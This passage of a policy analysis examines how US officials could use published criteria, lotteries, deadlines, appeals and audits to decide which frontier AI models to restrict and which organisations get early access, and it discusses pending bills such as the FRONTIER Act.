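Tests of what a model can do come closer to the actual concern, but they are harder to define, as Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI acknowledge in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. A test can miss a skill if the testers don't find the instructions that bring it out. Officials must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, and the dispute in June was about how easily users could get around them. A usable criterion would have to state how long safeguards must withstand skilled testers, perhaps 200 hours, before officials count them as effective.

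In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that the government select developers instead of models. Its test would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group argues that a system's abilities now depend on the software around the model and the computing power available to it, so a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. The test would also spare small companies. Weil and colleagues prefer a test based on computing power, which they think follows risk more closely than a developer's size does.

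| Test | When a developer can know the result | A model it could miss | A model it could catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | A small model trained to find software flaws | A huge model with no dangerous skills |
| Measured capability | After testing, if officials share the standard | One whose skills the testers failed to bring out | One that solves test problems but fails against real systems |
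| Developer's spending or revenue | From its own accounts | A start-up's dangerous model | A large company's harmless model |

Suppose a start-up spends $20 million and 4 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos 5 does. Only a capability test would identify it. De Mooy, like Weil and colleagues, would use computing power to decide which models to test, and this model would use too little to be selected. An agency could address this by also requiring notice from any developer whose own tests find one of the listed abilities.

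De Mooy wants the government to publish which kinds of ability lead to a restriction, how much evidence officials need, and how the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) reaches a decision. The government could do this without revealing the tests. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether officials would want to review it.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish the technical thresholds by adding a control to 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, once officials know which features of a model concern them. The same threshold would then apply to every developer, whereas a private letter applies to only one company. But an export control applies to foreigners, so officials could not use it to decide which American organisations should get a model first.

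### Which users to admit

A user's purpose is the criterion most closely related to the goals of Executive Order 14409, but it is also the easiest to fake on an application form. A security firm that looks for flaws in a client's network does much the same things as a criminal attacking it, so officials would need records of what the firm did and whose permission it had.

Security requirements are easier to check because an organisation can show that it protects its accounts, limits which employees can use the model and keeps logs. These requirements become unfair to small firms if officials ask for expensive certificates that add little protection. Security requirements also cannot guarantee that only the chosen group uses a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in May that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic had not released it to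 the public.

Identity checks failed in June because Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans. According to HSF Kramer, it later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship information. Better records would make a nationality rule workable, but nationality would still be a poor measure of risk. The rule would exclude a Canadian hospital while admitting an American criminal, and a hostile government could apply through an American front company.

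Mingyan Liu recommends published criteria for trusted partners in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, would draft them and invite public comment. The version in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) suggests four:

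- The organisation has contributed significantly to a critical infrastructure sector and has a specific use for the model.
- It can protect its access to the model.
- Its commercial gain is in proportion to the public benefit.
- It logs its use of the model and accepts responsibility for it.

A commercial relationship with the developer could not be the reason for admitting anyone, a rule that addresses the danger that developers will nominate their best customers. Officials would also re-examine partners periodically.

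The first and third criteria need more work. A new company may have an excellent use for the model but no past contribution to show. It is also unclear how an official would compare a bank's profit with the benefit of safer payments. The four criteria currently have no weights, so they would not determine who gets access when more organisations qualify than the developer can admit.

Liu's precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency set up in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The agency's advisory committee later urged it to clarify the requirements and process for joining. Large companies may well have been the most useful first members, but without clear criteria, smaller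 firms could not tell which requirements they failed to meet.

Officials may not need to fix the number of organisations that get access, because a model, unlike a radio frequency, can serve many at once. But each extra user makes a leak more likely, as Liu notes, and developers have limited computing power. If neither problem is serious, officials can publish minimum requirements and admit everyone who meets them. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August 2026.

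### Two hundred applicants for fifty places

In a hypothetical case, a developer can supply a new model to only 50 organisations for a month before its public release. Two hundred apply, and all of them can use the model safely. They include a bank with 40,000 employees, a city water utility with 1,400, and a 12-person security firm that protects the computers of 90 small hospitals. The bank already buys the developer's other models.

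Officials first try an unpublished list. They ask the developer for suggestions, and it names 45 good customers, including the bank. A senior official adds five organisations whose directors have called. The utility gets in because its director happened to meet the official at a conference, and the security firm hears about the list a month later. An outsider who saw only the 50 names could not tell that the utility had been lucky or that the firm had learned of the list too late. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) quotes another law firm, A&O Shearman, urging companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners, which is sensible advice when there are no written criteria.

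Next, officials publish three factors without weights, as the FCC did for broadcasters in 1965, and agree on these marks out of ten.

| Applicant | Importance of its systems | Ability to act on what the model finds | Lack of other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Water utility | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Security firm | 5 | 9 | 8 |

An official can reverse the ranking by changing only the weights. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the bank scores 7.6, the utility 7.0 and the firm 6.8. With weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent, the firm scores 7.7, the utility 7.3 and the bank 5.5.

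Officials then replace the factors with minimum requirements. An applicant must name the systems it will test, show that it has permission to test them, protect its accounts and keep logs. All 200 applicants meet these requirements, and a lottery fills the 50 places, so each has a 25 percent chance. There is a 42 percent chance that none of the three gets in. This is a real drawback if the utility's computers control the water supply of a large city.

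The agency can reduce that drawback without going back to private judgment. It could reserve 20 places for local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks. If 40 of the applicants, including the utility, belonged to these groups, the utility's chance would rise to 50 percent. The bank and the security firm would compete with 158 others for the remaining 30 places, so their chances would fall to about 19 percent. The agency could also give losing applicants priority for the next model, so that all 200 would have had a turn after four releases.

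Finally, suppose officials drop the reserved places and require every applicant to have at least 1,000 employees, because they think large organisations have better security. Eighty applicants qualify, so the bank and the utility each have a 62.5 percent chance, and the security firm has none.

| Method | Bank | Water utility | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished list | In, as a customer | In, by a chance meeting | Out, because it never heard |
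| Factors without weights | First or last of the three | Second | Last or first of the three |
| Minimum requirements and a lottery | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The same, with 20 reserved places | 19% | 50% | 19% |
| The same lottery, with a 1,000-employee minimum | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% |

The employee rule is precise and public, and officials could apply it honestly to everyone, but it is still favouritism. The firm had already met the security requirements, so its number of employees is no further evidence of whether it can use the model safely. The firm can at least see why it lost and ask for the reason behind the rule, as Susan Bechtel did at the FCC. Whether anyone must answer depends on the firm's right to appeal.

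The cellular lotteries of the 1980s attracted hundreds of thousands of speculators because winners could sell their licences. An AI lottery could avoid this by forbidding winners to transfer their places and treating companies under common ownership as one applicant.

### When a restriction ends

Officials can set an end date for a restriction on a model in advance, or keep the restriction in force until a new assessment shows that the model is safe enough. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the model may be as dangerous when the restriction ends as when it began. Requiring a new assessment ties the restriction more closely to the danger, but officials can prolong the restriction by doing nothing. AMD, for example, never got an answer to its application to supply Huawei.

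De Mooy would combine the two. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to restrict it and stated their reasons. Every review would end in one of five results: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

Officials could still stretch a 30-day limit by disputing when it began. De Mooy notes that OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 left the start date unclear. One solution would be to start the 30 days when the developer provides a working copy and give officials three days to point out anything missing.

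The period of early access needs its own limit, which the executive order does not set. Just Security notes that officials and a developer might never release a model beyond the early-access group. A rule could limit early access to 30 days as well, and let officials extend it only if they published a reason, such as a flaw that power companies needed more time to repair.

Automatic release is riskier for open models because their developers cannot switch them off if officials miss a deadline and later discover a danger. The developer of a closed model can, as Anthropic did within hours on June 12. A longer maximum period for open models would therefore be reasonable if officials published it in advance.

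The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. For any order, the Secretary would have to state the conditions for ending it and rescind it once the developer met them.

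A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, more than seven times as long as the controls on Anthropic's models lasted. The developer would be given reasons for the order, a hearing at which the government had to justify it, and access to a court, none of which Anthropic was guaranteed in June.

### Reasons, appeals and outside checks

Deadlines do little to help a company that doesn't know why officials refused it. De Mooy wants officials to give the developer the evidence, the reasoning and the standard they applied, leaving out only what would harm national security, and to explain how it can get the restriction lifted. The developer could then appeal to a different government authority. Refused users would need similar rights. The security firm in the example would need its appeal decided within days, because a decision after six months would come long after the public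 had the model.

A lottery reduces the work of explaining decisions. Officials would owe an explanation to applicants that failed the minimum requirements, but they would owe the 150 that lost the draw only proof that it was not rigged.

De Mooy also proposes a public log of waivers and extensions, but it would not show who had asked for them. A separate log could list every meeting, call and message between an applicant and the people deciding its case, with the date and subject. The FCC's opponents in the St. Louis television case learned of Harry Tenenbaum's private letter only through a congressional investigation. Officials could publicly record that a conversation about a software flaw took place without disclosing the flaw's details.

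Published statistics would help more in checking decisions about users than decisions about models. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. There would be perhaps a dozen models a year from a handful of companies, so these figures could reveal delays but hardly favouritism. Two hundred applicants for early access would give researchers more data. In the example, 80 of them have at least 1,000 employees, so a fair lottery would give those 80 about 20 of the 50 places. If they received 35, someone had almost certainly interfered, because a fair draw would give them at least that many less than once in 100,000 times.

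Decisions about models need an auditor who can read the secret files. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested giving this job to the Government Accountability Office and publishing a catalogue of test methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. An auditor could check, for example, whether officials had tested other companies' models with the method that defeated Fable 5's safeguards.

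The group also proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. If applied strictly, this rule could remove some of the government's best experts from the review of some of the most capable models. The NSA, for example, is part of the Defense Department, which spent the summer of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic.

The NSA currently helps to set the classified benchmark, and its director decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the testing instead and report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The director would still make the final decision, but a decision that contradicted the report would leave a record. Liu estimates the continuing cost at $20 million to $50 million a year for about 15 to 30 evaluations, or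 about $700,000 to $3.3 million each.

These centres depend on the Defense Department for money, not on AI companies, so they would be a better safeguard against favours to a developer than against pressure from the department. Liu concedes that they are not perfectly insulated.

Published criteria, public comment and records open to later review would not be unusual for decisions on access to AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that federal drug approvals, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits all combine these in some way.

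### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 2, the day President Trump signed his order. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a narrower bill drawn from that draft. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

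The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to publish their safety rules and undergo yearly audits. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not count as large, however capable its models were. It would still be subject to emergency orders, which apply to any developer whose training passes the computing threshold.

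The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still be able to restrict one for a different reason. The June 12 letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a future Commerce Secretary could argue that export law still allowed restrictions on that ground.

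The bill also would not settle who gets early access. An emergency order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could restrict a model for most users and leave it open to a few. The summary includes no criteria for choosing them.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the President temporarily restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These protections would apply whatever legal power the President used, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act. The centre describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

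Other bills concern testing. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill that would put the government's AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

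The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Objections to written criteria

A developer that knows the threshold can stop just short of it. Written criteria can also have welcome effects, as when a company improves its security to qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes counting affiliated companies together so that a large developer could not avoid the proposed spending limit by splitting in two. Officials can also keep a published power to review any model that a developer has deliberately kept below a threshold, as long as they explain each use of that power.

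If published criteria might help an enemy, officials can put the tests in a classified annex and publish the rest. The public rule could cover any model that can break into a well-protected company network without human help. The annex would describe the network, its flaws and the score that counts as success. This would be compatible with Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which 28 organisations asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

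Officials could keep adding to a classified annex until it contains everything that matters. The FRONTIER Act's rules for outside assessments of the largest developers suggest a partial remedy, because they would require public reports to describe what kind of material was left out and why. Officials could face the same requirement, and a judge or auditor with clearance could check that the annex contains only tests and no extra grounds for refusal.

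The case for secrecy also depends on officials having a standard to keep secret. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in a June post that the administration itself did not seem to know what a developer would have to do before it would allow broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. That may have changed when officials finished their framework in August, but outsiders cannot tell.

The objection that rules go out of date is stronger. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds only every two years and delay any change by at least another 180 days. Weil and colleagues regard updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They recommend regular review dates, updates by people with enough expertise, and a statement of purpose that limits how far officials can extend the rule. An agency could review its thresholds every six months and publish its reasons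 for keeping or changing them.

Criteria for users should last longer than criteria for models, because a water utility's security needs change more slowly than the models do. Liu estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million and keeping them current would cost less than $1 million a year. If clear criteria saved applicants and officials a combined $10,000 per application, a hypothetical figure, the drafting would pay for itself after 250 applications. Covering the upkeep would take up to 100 more applications each year. That many applications is plausible if organisations apply for every new model, but not if the government needs only one list.

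In an emergency, officials may have no time to consult anyone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to. Written criteria can include an override for emergencies. For example, the Secretary could restrict a model at once, send the developer specific reasons within two days and ask a second agency to confirm the danger within a week. The restriction would end if the second agency disagreed. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Secretary skip advance notice if the danger were too imminent to allow it.

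How narrow an override is depends on what triggers it. The FRONTIER Act requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds exclude minor dangers, but the bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which leaves much to the Secretary's judgment. The hearing and the court review would therefore matter more than the definition.

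### Open models

A list of approved users has little value if anyone can download an equally capable model. The White House framework leaves out open models, and Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, one practical reason export controls have excluded open models is that nobody can contain them after publication.

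Restricting a closed model is still useful if open models lag behind it. If an open model will match it in six months, hospitals and power companies have six months to fix the security flaws it finds. After that, the restriction mostly hurts defenders, because attackers can use the open model. The criteria could end a restriction automatically once an open model reached the same score on the government's tests. American developers would then not lose customers to a foreign competitor whose model was just as dangerous.

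Weil and colleagues suggest generally exempting open models but allowing officials to restrict one in some cases. Officials would need strong evidence that the model materially increased a specific risk and that no milder measure would be enough. Even good evidence would come too late once a developer had published the model, so this exception would work only if officials could test the model before release.

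### The case against any restriction

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida research group that favours limited government, thinks officials should not control model releases at all. Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), published a month before the executive order, describes how China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public AI services in 2023. Regulators then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics.

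Loesel expects officials in Washington to face the same temptation. Developers earn nothing from a model until they can release it, so officials can demand concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later object to a model's answers that conflict with federal policy. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case were troubled by this danger of prior restraint. Loesel would keep voluntary testing, in which developers could send models to the Commerce Department's AI centre a few weeks before release.

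China is an imperfect comparison because American developers, unlike Chinese ones, can go to independent courts. But written criteria could make Loesel's problem worse in one respect, because a restriction scheme with its own rules, budget and staff would be harder to abolish than a few improvised letters.

Voluntary testing alone would not have prevented the June restriction, however. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer, and Commerce restricted the model anyway under an existing power. To get the result Loesel wants, Congress would have to take that power away. If a developer then released a model that let criminals shut down hospitals, officials could warn the public and prosecute the criminals, but they could not order the developer to withdraw the model.
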